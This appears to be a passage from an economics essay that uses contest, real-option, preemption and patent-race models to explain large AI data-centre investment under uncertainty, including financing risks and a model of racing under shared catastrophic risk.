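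For instance, suppose one firm's research will show whether the odds of transformative AI are 9 percent or 1 percent, and its rival knows only that the two are equally likely. In equilibrium, the rival spends 1 percent of the stake. The informed firm spends 2 percent if the odds are 9 percent and nothing if they are 1 percent, so it also averages 1 percent. The uninformed firm wins two contests out of three, but often only because the other firm knew the prize was probably worthless. A company that sees a confident rival spending heavily therefore has to judge whether the rival knows something or is merely optimistic. Einy and colleagues also found that neither the equal average spending nor the uninformed firm's higher chance of winning carries over to contests with more than two players.

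### How much of the investment is too much

In the lottery and the auction, spending decides who wins but does not make the prize any larger, so almost all of it is wasted from the firms' joint point of view. Data centres also produce something customers want, so some investment is worthwhile, and the question is how far competition pushes firms beyond that amount. *The AI investment race*, the BIS working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models the boom as a dynamic contest for a few dominant positions. A firm that invests more improves its own chance of winning one and lowers everyone else's. Because it ignores the harm to the others, it invests more than the technology's return to society would justify.

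Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's quantities using company accounts and disclosed deals. The estimate of 1.5 times the efficient level comes from what the paper calls a conservative baseline. If that ratio applied to the four companies' 2026 guidance of $720 to 740 billion, about $240 billion would be excess. This figure is rough because the model describes the whole build-out, not these four companies in one year.

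Over-investment rises to around three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers respond less to a fall in price. This is probably because new capacity then adds little to the industry's revenue. If the supply of computing doubles and its price has to halve before customers will buy it all, the industry earns no more than before, and a firm that expands can gain only at its rivals' expense, much as in the lottery with its fixed prize. If the price has to fall by only 29 percent, the industry's revenue grows by about 41 percent, and more of the investment pays for itself.

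Some evidence points to under-investment. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds too little investment when rivals' strategies are held fixed. It also tests a game in which developers decide when to release new models, and a planner acting for society would still release them more often than competing developers do. Rivals' reactions therefore do not explain all of the disagreement with the BIS paper. But the game has an equilibrium in non-random choices only for some release costs. The two papers also study different assets, and an industry could build too many data centres while releasing too few improved models.

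### Debt and circular financing

In the simple contest, a losing firm wastes only its own money, but borrowing spreads the loss to others. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from funding AI investment out of cash flow to funding it with debt. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, debt makes a bust worse through fire sales. AI hardware is specialised, so the natural buyers for a failed company's chips are other AI companies, which are likely to be short of money at the same time. The chips sell for very little, lenders recover less, and the losses grow with the amount of debt.

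Circular financing adds a second link between the firms. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes the usual arrangement, in which a chipmaker or cloud company buys shares in an AI laboratory or a smaller data-centre operator. The laboratory or operator in turn commits to buying chips or computing power from its new shareholder over several years. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company records $10 billion of revenue, but no money has come in from outside.

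Such a deal can still make sense for both sides. The laboratory gets computing power it could not otherwise afford, and the cloud company gets a share of the prize if the laboratory wins, so it is in effect competing through the laboratory. But if the laboratory fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a customer. Rungcharoenkitkul analyses the network of these holdings and finds that stress at one firm could spread to others in this way, especially if the network is concentrated. Outsiders would struggle to foresee this because, as the BIS report notes, companies disclose little about the terms, and a borrower may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

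The annual report uses the same kind of contest model to calculate the sector's net surplus, defined as revenue minus capital spending and the cost of servicing debt. It considers cumulative capital spending of $2 to 4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030 under two scenarios. In the good scenario, AI brings in all the revenue that firms expect. In the bad one, its productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The surplus shrinks as spending rises and can turn negative in the bad scenario. Firms that commit early, hoping for a head start, make a negative surplus both more likely and more costly.

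### Do early leads last?

Every figure above depends on how long the winner stays ahead. A stake of $20 trillion might mean an extra $2 trillion a year for ten years. If rivals caught up after four months, the stake would be about $670 billion, and four firms, each with a credence of 5 percent, would spend $25 billion in total instead of $750 billion. The assumption that the winner takes most of the market matters as much as the credence does.

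In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a race between two economies, one of which gets transformative AI 3 to 24 months before the other. The leader pulls ahead as its AI spreads through its economy, improves with use, and generates extra income to buy more hardware, while imitation helps the follower catch up. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 percent of the simulations. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap kept growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

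These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the uncertain quantities, so they are not forecasts. The most important quantity is how much a lead in AI speeds up or slows further progress. Sytsma drew this feedback evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five in eight simulations assumed that a lead would reinforce itself. Nearly four in five of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. The simulations show that a short lead could become permanent if AI speeds up its own development enough, but they provide little evidence about whether it will.

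The results are also about economies, and leads between companies should be shorter. A country that falls behind has less income to spend on hardware, but a company that falls behind can raise money from investors who still believe in it, hire its rival's researchers, and buy chips from the same supplier.

Sales of current models suggest that a company's lead does not last by itself. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracked models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Its revenue in dollars hardly changed, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold in the meantime. Customers with long contracts or complicated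 systems probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's do.

A company's position lasts longer than any one of its models because the data, methods and skills behind one model help it build the next. The paper estimates that after a release puts a developer ahead, its lead in capability shrinks by 39 to 50 percent a year. That is still fast enough that a developer has to keep winning new rounds to stay in front, which gives it a reason to keep spending even if no single round is worth much.

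Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also limit the winner's profits. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The lag was longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched scores that closed models had reached at least six months earlier.

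If a free model is almost as good as the best one, the owner of the best one can't charge much more for it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this prospect has alarmed people who follow the industry, because it would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. However, the measured lags between free models and the best ones may understate the leaders' advantage, since they compare only released models and a company may have a better one it hasn't released. And if AI begins to speed up its own development, a three-month lead could mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

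Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market for large AI models, though fiercely competitive today, could become concentrated among fewer companies. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with more customers can spread the cost among them and afford a better model next time. They warn that one company's advantages could build up until others can't compete, and that companies that own several stages of production, such as cloud computing and the models that run on it, could shut out rivals.

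The evidence so far better fits a market with several leaders, each of which must keep spending to hold its place, than one with a single permanent winner. Having several leaders does not by itself reduce total spending. If there is room for three of the four firms, and each place is worth a third of the original prize, the firms still spend $1 trillion on average in the all-pay auction. This is because each would pay up to the full expected value of a place rather than be the one without. They would have no reason to outspend one another only if there were room for all four.

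## Why firms do not wait for better evidence

A contest model can show how much a firm should spend, but not when. A company that doubts transformative AI could keep its money for a few years and build only if the evidence improves. Waiting is often better for a firm without rivals, even when building now would be profitable. Competition usually removes the advantage of waiting, though under some conditions it makes firms wait longer than they would without rivals.

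### What waiting is worth to a lone firm

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100, so building today brings an expected profit of $300. A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price has risen, in which case it makes a profit of $850. The chance of that is one half, so waiting is worth half of $850, discounted by a year, or $386. That is $86 more than building today, because the firm avoids owning a factory when widgets sell for $50.

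A firm gains from waiting only if it can't recover all the money it spent after building and can still build later. An AI company could recover some of its money because, as Pichai argued, spare data centres have other uses. This makes waiting less valuable, but it still has some value.

Economists call the chance to invest later a real option, by analogy with the financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook gives a general rule that a firm should wait until the project's value reaches *b*/(*b* − 1) times its cost. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain *b* in terms of delay. If a firm holds out for a value 1 percent higher, it will probably have to wait longer, and a dollar received at that later date is worth about *b* percent less today. The firm should therefore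 invest soon after the project breaks even if *b* is large, but hold out for much more if *b* is close to 1.

When the project's value rises and falls by random percentages, *b* is the solution above 1 of

½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*b* − *r* = 0.

Here *σ* is the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value), *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the payout rate, the income a firm gives up each year by waiting, as a share of the project's value. With a volatility of 40 percent and interest and payout rates of 5 percent, *b* is about 1.44 and the factor *b*/(*b* − 1) is about 3.3. A firm should therefore not start a programme that costs $100 billion until it is worth $330 billion. If the programme is worth $200 billion now, starting at once gains $100 billion, while waiting until it is worth $330 billion has a present value of $112 billion.

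The factor depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 1.9 if volatility is 20 percent, close to McDonald and Siegel's (1986) finding that, for reasonable values, a firm should wait until benefits are twice the cost. If volatility is 40 percent and the payout rate is 10 percent, the factor is 2.1. A cloud company with customers waiting for capacity has a high payout rate, so it has less reason to delay investing than a laboratory whose income is far in the future.

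In the two-firm example, a firm whose rival stayed out needed a credence of 10 percent to invest. A factor of 3.3 would raise that to 33 percent. This is a rough guide, because a credence cannot keep rising by random percentages once it nears 100 percent. Still, a doubtful firm with no rivals should want much stronger evidence before investing than it would need to expect to break even.

### How a rival uses up the value of waiting

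*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology. Both have a reason to wait because the technology gets cheaper with time, but the first to adopt earns more until the other follows. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) sets out the argument by working backwards from the last investment.

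Suppose building costs $2 trillion today and gets about 18 percent cheaper each year. A firm earns nothing from the technology until it builds, then $100 billion a year while it is alone and $30 billion a year once both firms have built. The discount rate is 10 percent. Whichever firm builds second does best to wait until year 15, when the cost has fallen far enough for $30 billion a year to justify it, and its gain is worth $45 billion today. If its rival could not build before it, the first firm would build in year 9, for a gain worth $116 billion today.

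That plan cannot last, because the firm due to follow could build just before year 9 and take the larger gain. Its rival would then want to build slightly earlier. Building earlier means paying more for the technology, but it is worthwhile as long as leading earns more than following.

| Year of first investment | Gain from leading ($bn) | Gain from following ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 116 | 45 |
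| 7 | 95 | 45 |
| 6 | 62 | 45 |
| 5.65 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 4 | 45 |

The steps stop at about five years and eight months, because a firm would rather let its rival go first than move any earlier. Both firms end up with $45 billion, and moving early has used up the extra $71 billion that a secure leader would have made. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation.

The same logic applies when the value of the technology is uncertain. If the first firm to invest takes the whole prize, neither can wait until the expected payoff is 3.3 times the cost, because the other would invest at 3.2 times. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) points out that two equal firms will then invest as soon as the expected return is slightly positive. In the two-firm example, the credence needed to justify investing drops from 33 percent back to 10 percent.

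Displacement loss can lower the credence threshold further. Suppose that moving first guarantees victory if the technology works. At a credence of 5 percent, the firm that moves first expects to be worth $1,950 billion and the other $1,900 billion, so each would rather lead than follow. Both would keep $2,000 billion if neither moved, but they can hold back only if each trusts the other to do so. A firm that expects its rival to move should go first at any credence above 3.3 percent.

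Fudenberg and Tirole found that rents need not be equal among three or more firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler examined a version in which rents are equal and several firms may invest at the same time. If the second of three firms earns much more than the third, firms compete early to be second. A firm that wanted to be first would have to build even earlier, and would have the market to itself only briefly. When two firms would each earn almost as much as one would alone, that brief lead isn't worth the extra cost, so the first two firms build together. Several companies may therefore announce huge data centres in the same quarter without copying one another or sharing a new optimism about AI.

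All this assumes that each firm knows what its rival can do. In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks found that even small doubts about a rival's ability to innovate can keep firms from competing away all their gains.

### When both rivals hold back

Fudenberg and Tirole also identified cases in which both firms adopt late. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) restates their condition, which is that the most each firm can get by adopting together must be at least as much as either could get by leading. This can happen when firms already earn a good income that the new technology would largely replace. It could not happen in the numerical example because the firms had no income before they built.

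Weeds found a further reason to delay. In her model, two firms can start research towards a patent whose value fluctuates. A firm's chance of success in any month doesn't depend on how long it has been researching, so the firm that starts second can still win. But once one firm starts, its rival risks losing the patent every month it waits, so the rival soon starts too. A firm that foresees this may put off starting to avoid setting off a race. Weeds compares the firms to distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the course, until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

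Firms are more likely to delay if the patent's value is volatile, the discount rate is high or the hazard rate is low. Weeds's formulas give the following results for 40 percent volatility, a 5 percent interest rate and no expected growth in the patent's value.

| Each firm's yearly chance of success | A lone firm starts when the patent is worth | The first of two rivals starts when it is worth |
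|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 times the cost | 2.2 times the cost |
| 2% | 11.5 times the cost | 14.8 times the cost, if both hold back |

At 10 percent, competition more than halves the value at which research begins. At 2 percent, it can delay research past the point where a lone firm would start. The firms could also race early at 2 percent, but only because each fears the other will start a race, and both would do better to wait.

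This counts against the idea that firms rush into a technology they doubt. In Weeds's model, firms know that the invention is possible and are unsure only when it will come, but a firm that thinks success is remote should likewise worry less about a rival's head start. If companies are building data centres to pre-empt rivals, they probably either think a rival could succeed fairly soon or are competing for something nearer than transformative AI, such as cloud customers.

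Data centres also differ from a single research project because companies keep adding to them. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that invest repeatedly in a growing market and reaches a compatible result. If demand is volatile enough, both firms invest together at the date that is best for society. On this account, high uncertainty about AI could have made the companies more patient, though commentators often cite it as a reason to expect a reckless race.

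### A disaster that strikes both firms

The models so far leave out the possibility that the technology causes a catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of a large catastrophe does not restore the value of waiting if the catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally.

Tan's model has two players, which can be countries or companies, deciding when to deploy transformative AI. Let *A* be the value of the technology if it is safe, *q* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. The one that deploys second gets a share *s* of the value, which may be zero. The leader then expects

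(1 − *s*)*qA* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects

*sqA* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever *A* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*s*)*q*), a threshold that does not depend on *D*.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the technology is 90 percent likely to be safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $5 trillion, and the follower earns nothing. Leading beats following once the technology is worth $111 billion. But deployment has a positive expected return only above $667 billion, because the gains must also cover an expected $500 billion of damage. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At $400 billion, the leader expects to lose $240 billion but deploys anyway because it would expect to lose $500 billion as the follower.

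A costlier catastrophe widens the region. If *D* doubles to $10 trillion, deployment is worthwhile on its own merits only above $1,222 billion, but players still prefer leading to following from $111 billion. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to refrain. In Tan's model, a player that refrains still suffers a catastrophe, but one caused by its rival.

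One remedy is to share the prize. Tan calculates that the incentive to deploy too early disappears if the loser's share is at least

*s*\* = (1 − *q*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*).

In the example, the required share is 500/1,100, or about 45 percent. Leading then beats following only if the winnings exceed $1,222 billion. Deployment benefits the two players together above the same threshold, counting the damage to both. As the expected damage grows, the required share approaches one half, so rivals facing a severe risk would have to agree to split the winnings almost equally. They would have to sign the agreement before they knew who would win, and it would have to remain enforceable against the winner.

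Tan's other remedy is to make the leader post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan sets the required amount at twice *D*, or $10 trillion in the example, and concedes that nobody could post it for a truly global disaster. That figure assumes that the leader forfeits the collateral only if the system proves unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes, the leader would forfeit it for deploying without a certificate whether or not disaster followed, so $1 trillion would have the same effect.

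### Does the disaster really cancel out?

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only because Tan compares a leader and a follower when the technology is equally safe for both. Tan assumes that research makes AI safer over time, but gives both players the same deployment date, so a firm's own haste can't affect the risk. If holding back would make the technology safer, the loss would matter to the comparison again.

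Suppose a firm in the example holds back, and its rival, now less hurried, tests its system for longer and cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 9 percent. Reducing the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $50 billion, so the value at which the firm would rather lead rises from $111 billion to $167 billion. For a $50 trillion catastrophe, it rises to $667 billion. In this case a bigger disaster does deter deployment, and how strongly depends on how much one firm's restraint reduces the risk. Tan's result is therefore most plausible for a firm with many equally reckless rivals and least plausible for one of two leaders who set each other's pace.

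Believing that its system is safer than a rival's can also push a firm to deploy. Suppose a firm thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 85 percent. Letting the rival go first would add an expected $250 billion of damage, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the firm should deploy even if the technology is worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and notes that it grows with *D*. If each of two firms thinks its own system is safer, both have this motive, and at least one of them is wrong. On Tan's account, a small early disaster that made everyone more afraid of a large one would then speed up the race. The same warning could slow the race if holding back makes a rival more careful.

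Tan also assumes that the rival will accelerate by default, and so compares leading with following. A firm that expected its rival to hold off indefinitely would instead compare leading with the status quo. In the suicide region, leading brings an expected loss and the status quo does not, so the firm would hold off too. Mutual restraint would fail if both firms foresaw a time when the technology would be valuable enough for one of them to deploy regardless. Fudenberg and Tirole's backward reasoning implies that deployment would then happen before that date. Tan's equations give the values at which leading is better than following, but not the date of deployment or the value of waiting for information.

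Reliable monitoring of rivals' progress could help for a while. Tan argues that a leader could wait if it saw that its rival was years behind, but a laggard that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

The model also leaves out doubt about whether the technology will work, which matters for data centres. Its players already have a technology they can deploy and are unsure only whether it is safe. A company deciding on a new data centre today has to multiply any eventual prize by its credence that the technology will work. If the $100 billion were construction spending and the company's credence were 5 percent, leading would beat following only if the prize exceeded $2,222 billion. Tan's argument could therefore explain why companies recklessly rush to deploy at the end of a race, but not why a doubtful company entered it.

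### Securing power, chips and buildings early

A company may have to commit early even if no rival is about to win, because chips are scarce, and so are the land, power and labour that the Sequoia essay mentioned. Weeds notes that a shortage of skilled workers would add to the advantage of investing early.

In Pindyck's factory example, the firm gained by waiting because it could still build if the price rose. But if there is only one suitable site, a 22 percent chance of losing it to another company after a price rise is enough to cancel the whole advantage of waiting. The risk of losing the site matters most when the price rises, because every company then wants it. If the price falls, the firm won't want the site anyway.

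Companies have been making such commitments years in advance. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $924.4 billion in purchase commitments in Alphabet's report for the third quarter of 2026. These cover chips, servers and electricity, as well as unrelated items such as video rights. Leases for data centres and energy that had not yet begun came to another $130.5 billion, bringing the total to more than $1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter record that Microsoft's leases not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with some starting as late as the company's 2031 financial year.

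Some of these contracts leave more flexibility than others. A company that reserves a building and its power supply can still decide later how many chips to put in it, while a binding order for chips removes that choice. Reserving only the building and power could be a sensible compromise for a doubtful firm, because the building lasts for decades, while the chips cost more and soon go out of date. The commitments show that Alphabet and Microsoft are unwilling to wait for capacity, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much they could still cut if the evidence turned against transformative AI.

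Alphabet has also exposed itself to other companies' failures. Rijo reports that it has given guarantees worth $98.5 billion, covering other companies' power equipment and data centres. For example, it has promised to pay for some buildings if their tenants can't. Tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI has collapsed, which is also when Alphabet would have the least use for the space.

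## Racing for an invention that may be impossible

A company that has built a data centre must still decide each year how hard to pursue transformative AI and whether to continue. Patent-race models describe such decisions. By spending more, a firm raises its hazard rate, which is its chance of making the discovery in any short period, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. If one firm has a hazard rate of 10 percent a year and its rivals have a combined 30 percent, it has a one in four chance of winning, and the race lasts two and a half years on average. The early models assume that the invention is possible. Later ones drop that assumption, so they fit a firm that doubts transformative AI much better.

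### Paying up front or year by year

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, had each firm pay once, at the start, for a hazard rate that lasts until somebody succeeds. If *h* is the firm's hazard rate, *a* the combined hazard rate of its rivals, *r* the discount rate, *V* the prize and *x* the payment, its expected profit is

*hV*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation: a reformulation*, had firms pay *x* every year until the race ends. Expected profit is then

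(*hV* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*),

minus any fixed cost of entering. This small change reverses one of Loury's main results. When more rivals enter, each firm spends less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's.

The table gives an example with a prize of $1 trillion and a discount rate of 5 percent. A hazard rate of 10 percent costs $100 billion up front or $50 billion a year, and a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate.

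| Firms | Up-front payment per firm ($bn) | Average wait (years) | Yearly payment per firm ($bn) | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 4.6 | 29 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 86 | 2.7 | 38 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 51 | 1.8 | 44 | 1.3 |

If firms pay up front, another rival lowers each firm's chance of winning without lowering its costs. If they pay yearly, a firm also stops paying once a rival succeeds. More rivals also make staying in the race less valuable, so a firm gains more by finishing now. Either way, the invention arrives sooner when more firms compete.

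An AI company pays both up front for buildings and year by year for staff, electricity and replacement chips, so theory alone can't tell us whether another competitor makes each company spend more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar ambiguity in a model of AI laboratories that share a risk of catastrophe. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the total risk at a given research effort stays the same, but each may slow down if every newcomer adds its own risk.

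In both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's, each firm spends more than would be best for society, given the number of firms, for the same reason as in the BIS model of AI investment. Too many firms may also enter. If the four firms in the example acted together, each would pay $21 billion up front instead of $86 billion in Loury's model, or $7.6 billion a year instead of $38 billion in Lee and Wilde's. These comparisons assume that the prize equals society's whole gain. If customers would keep much of the benefit, society would want the invention sooner and the excess spending would be smaller.

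### Leaders and followers

In both models, as in Weeds's, a firm that has worked for five years is no nearer to success than one that has just started. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this is not really a race, because no firm can get ahead. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with experience, and research would be profitable for one firm but not for two if both persisted to the end.

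A head start of any size then drives the other firm out. Both firms lose money at first, but the leader is the first to have enough experience for continuing to be worthwhile even against a rival. From then on the leader will not quit, so the follower has to. The follower foresees this and drops out immediately, even if it is only a week behind and almost as likely to make the discovery. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, notes that the races Harris and Vickers modelled in 1985 end the same way. In those races firms move predictably from one stage to the next, so a follower cannot catch up by luck.

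A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of taking the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for this by splitting the research into two stages, each taking a random amount of time to complete. Suppose the prize is $1 trillion, the discount rate is 5 percent and each stage has a hazard rate of 20 percent a year. The first stage costs a firm $50 billion a year and the second $100 billion. It is worthwhile for both firms to compete in the first stage, because a firm that reaches the second stage alone can expect to make $400 billion.

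Once one firm reaches the second stage, the other has less to gain by following, because two firms in that stage would expect only $222 billion each. A 20 percent yearly chance of $222 billion is worth about $44 billion a year, but pursuing it costs $50 billion. The firm still in the first stage therefore quits, even if it started first. It would continue if the prize were $1.1 trillion.

Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, the follower may catch up before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay shrinks, the follower again quits immediately.

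Harris and Vickers (1987) and Grossman and Shapiro (1987) modeled races in which progress is random and firms choose how hard to work. In these models the leader works harder than the follower, because one more success may win the leader the prize, while the follower needs a success just to draw level. The leader's advantage therefore tends to grow, and firms spend most when they are level. Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, found that a leader never quits against an identical firm, while the follower quits once the gap is large. But a leader may quit if the firms value the invention differently, so a follower with a large business to defend could outlast a leader with less at stake.

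Doraszelski's own model reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about effort. A firm's chance of success at any moment depends on both the knowledge it has built up and its current work. The leader's knowledge already gives it a good chance of winning, so it gains less than the follower from succeeding today, and the follower eventually works harder. The follower may still work less at first if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. Doraszelski cites studies of industries in which firms that had fallen behind tried to catch up.

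### Learning from failure

Assuming a known, constant hazard rate means assuming that the invention is possible, because somebody is then certain to succeed eventually. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) dropped this assumption. Firms unsure whether an invention is possible can learn from how long they have tried without success.

From here on, *p* is a firm's credence that the invention is possible at all, and the hazard rate applies only if it is. Suppose *p* starts at 20 percent and the firms' combined hazard rate is 0.2 a year. If the invention is possible, the chance of five years without success is *S* = *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. If it is impossible, failure is certain. Bayes' rule gives the new credence as

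*pS*/(*pS* + 1 − *p*) = 0.074/0.874,

or about 8 percent. Five years of failure have cut the firm's credence by more than half, even if nothing else has happened to discourage it.

Failure counts as evidence only to the extent that the firm expected success by then. If the combined hazard rate had been 0.02 a year, the same five years would have lowered credence only from 20 to 18 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent at a rate of 0.8. Another year without transformative AI should therefore make a firm much less confident if it expected success soon, but only slightly less if it always thought success was decades away.

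Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, showed that firms cut their spending as they become more pessimistic, and may leave the race. In a related model, from Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, a firm's research effort equals its credence that the invention is possible multiplied by the effort it would make if it were sure. Cost rises with the square of effort, so a firm with a credence of 20 percent makes a fifth of the effort of a firm that is certain and spends only a twenty-fifth as much. Large budgets at doubtful firms are therefore even harder to explain in Hussain's model than in the Tullock lottery, where spending fell only in proportion to credence.

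With more rivals, firms put in more effort early and less later. By Hussain's formula, going from two firms to four raises each firm's effort by 29 percent at any given level of confidence that the invention is possible. But the combined hazard rate rises to about 2.6 times its previous level, so each month of failure is stronger evidence that the invention is impossible, and firms cut back sooner.

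Hussain's example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can produce energy at room temperature. Two scientists at the University of Utah, rushing to beat a rival team, announced it in 1989 after a single experiment. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. Research tapered off, though a few scientists continued. The early models can't produce this pattern because their firms never have reason to conclude that the goal is unachievable.

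### When to give up

In the simplest case, a firm works at a fixed pace. It pays a net running cost of *c* a year, and its hazard rate is *h* if the invention is possible. Over a short time *dt*, it pays *c dt* for a chance *ph dt* of winning *V*. It should continue while

*phV* ≥ *c*, or *p* ≥ *c*/(*hV*).

Further failure can only lower *p*, so research that is not worth its cost today will not become worth it later, and the firm need not look further ahead when deciding whether to stop. With a cost of $10 billion a year, a hazard rate of 0.1 and a prize of $1 trillion, the firm should stop when *p* falls to 10 percent.

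The rival's hazard rate does not appear in this condition, because the possibility that a rival wins the prize tomorrow changes neither the cost of today's research nor its chance of success. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, derive the same kind of rule for firms that differ in their costs, prizes and abilities. A rival only makes the firm reach its cutoff sooner. Starting from 20 percent, a lone firm in the example gives up after about eight years, and two equal firms give up after about four.

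The two cases involve the same total amount of research, so competition causes no overspending here. The waste in Loury's model came from firms paying more and more for small gains in speed, which they can't do when the pace of research is fixed. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) studies a two-stage race and finds that the cutoff at which firms stop is socially efficient for relatively low-value products, though firms may still experiment too much. For high-value products, firms may stop too early.

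A rival does affect the cutoff if the firm has an existing business to lose. Take the established firm from the earlier example, which is worth $2,000 billion now and $3,000 billion if it succeeds. Without a rival, success gains it $1,000 billion, so its cutoff is 10 percent. Suppose instead that it has a rival with a hazard rate of 0.1 that will never give up, and that the discount rate is 5 percent. If the invention is possible and the firm quits, its existing business lasts only until the rival succeeds, so it is worth $667 billion. Success then gains the firm $2,333 billion, and its cutoff falls to 4.3 percent. Starting from 20 percent, it would stay in the race for about eight and a half years instead of four.

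This effect depends on the rival continuing. Suppose instead that both firms are established, and each can see at once if the other quits for good. If one quits at a credence of 8 percent, the other no longer faces a threat, so its cutoff returns to 10 percent and it quits too. Each firm can foresee this, so both can safely stop at 10 percent, as a lone firm would. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a race that risks a disaster.

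Displacement loss therefore keeps a doubtful firm in the race only if the firm expects its rival to continue without it. The rival might be more confident, for example, or able to continue in secret. It might also be a newcomer with no old business, whose cutoff would be 3.3 percent, as in the two-firm model.

The rule also excludes costs that a firm can no longer avoid. If half of the $10 billion a year is rent that the firm owes whether or not it continues, and it can't sublet the space, its cutoff falls from 10 to 5 percent. The firm may then rationally continue at odds that would have been too low to justify starting.

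### Learning from a rival

A rival's partial success makes the rival more likely to win, but it can also show that the goal is attainable. Choi describes the encouraging effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Suppose a firm's credence has fallen to 8 percent, just below its 10 percent cutoff for continuing, when a rival demonstrates part of the technology. If that demonstration is six times as likely when the whole invention is possible as when it isn't, the firm's credence rises to 34 percent. The firm should then continue, even if being further behind doubles its cutoff to 20 percent. In the multi-stage models where firms are certain the invention is possible, the same news could only discourage the firm. Partial progress can also make people more confident that transformative AI is possible, even in years when nobody builds it.

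The encouragement may not last through the whole race. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) shows that if firms can hide their successes and leave when they like, a rival's intermediate success late in the race need not affect a firm's incentives. Concealment also deprives other firms of useful evidence. *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) shows that sharing experimental results can lead to more experimentation when researchers are unsure whether a breakthrough is feasible.

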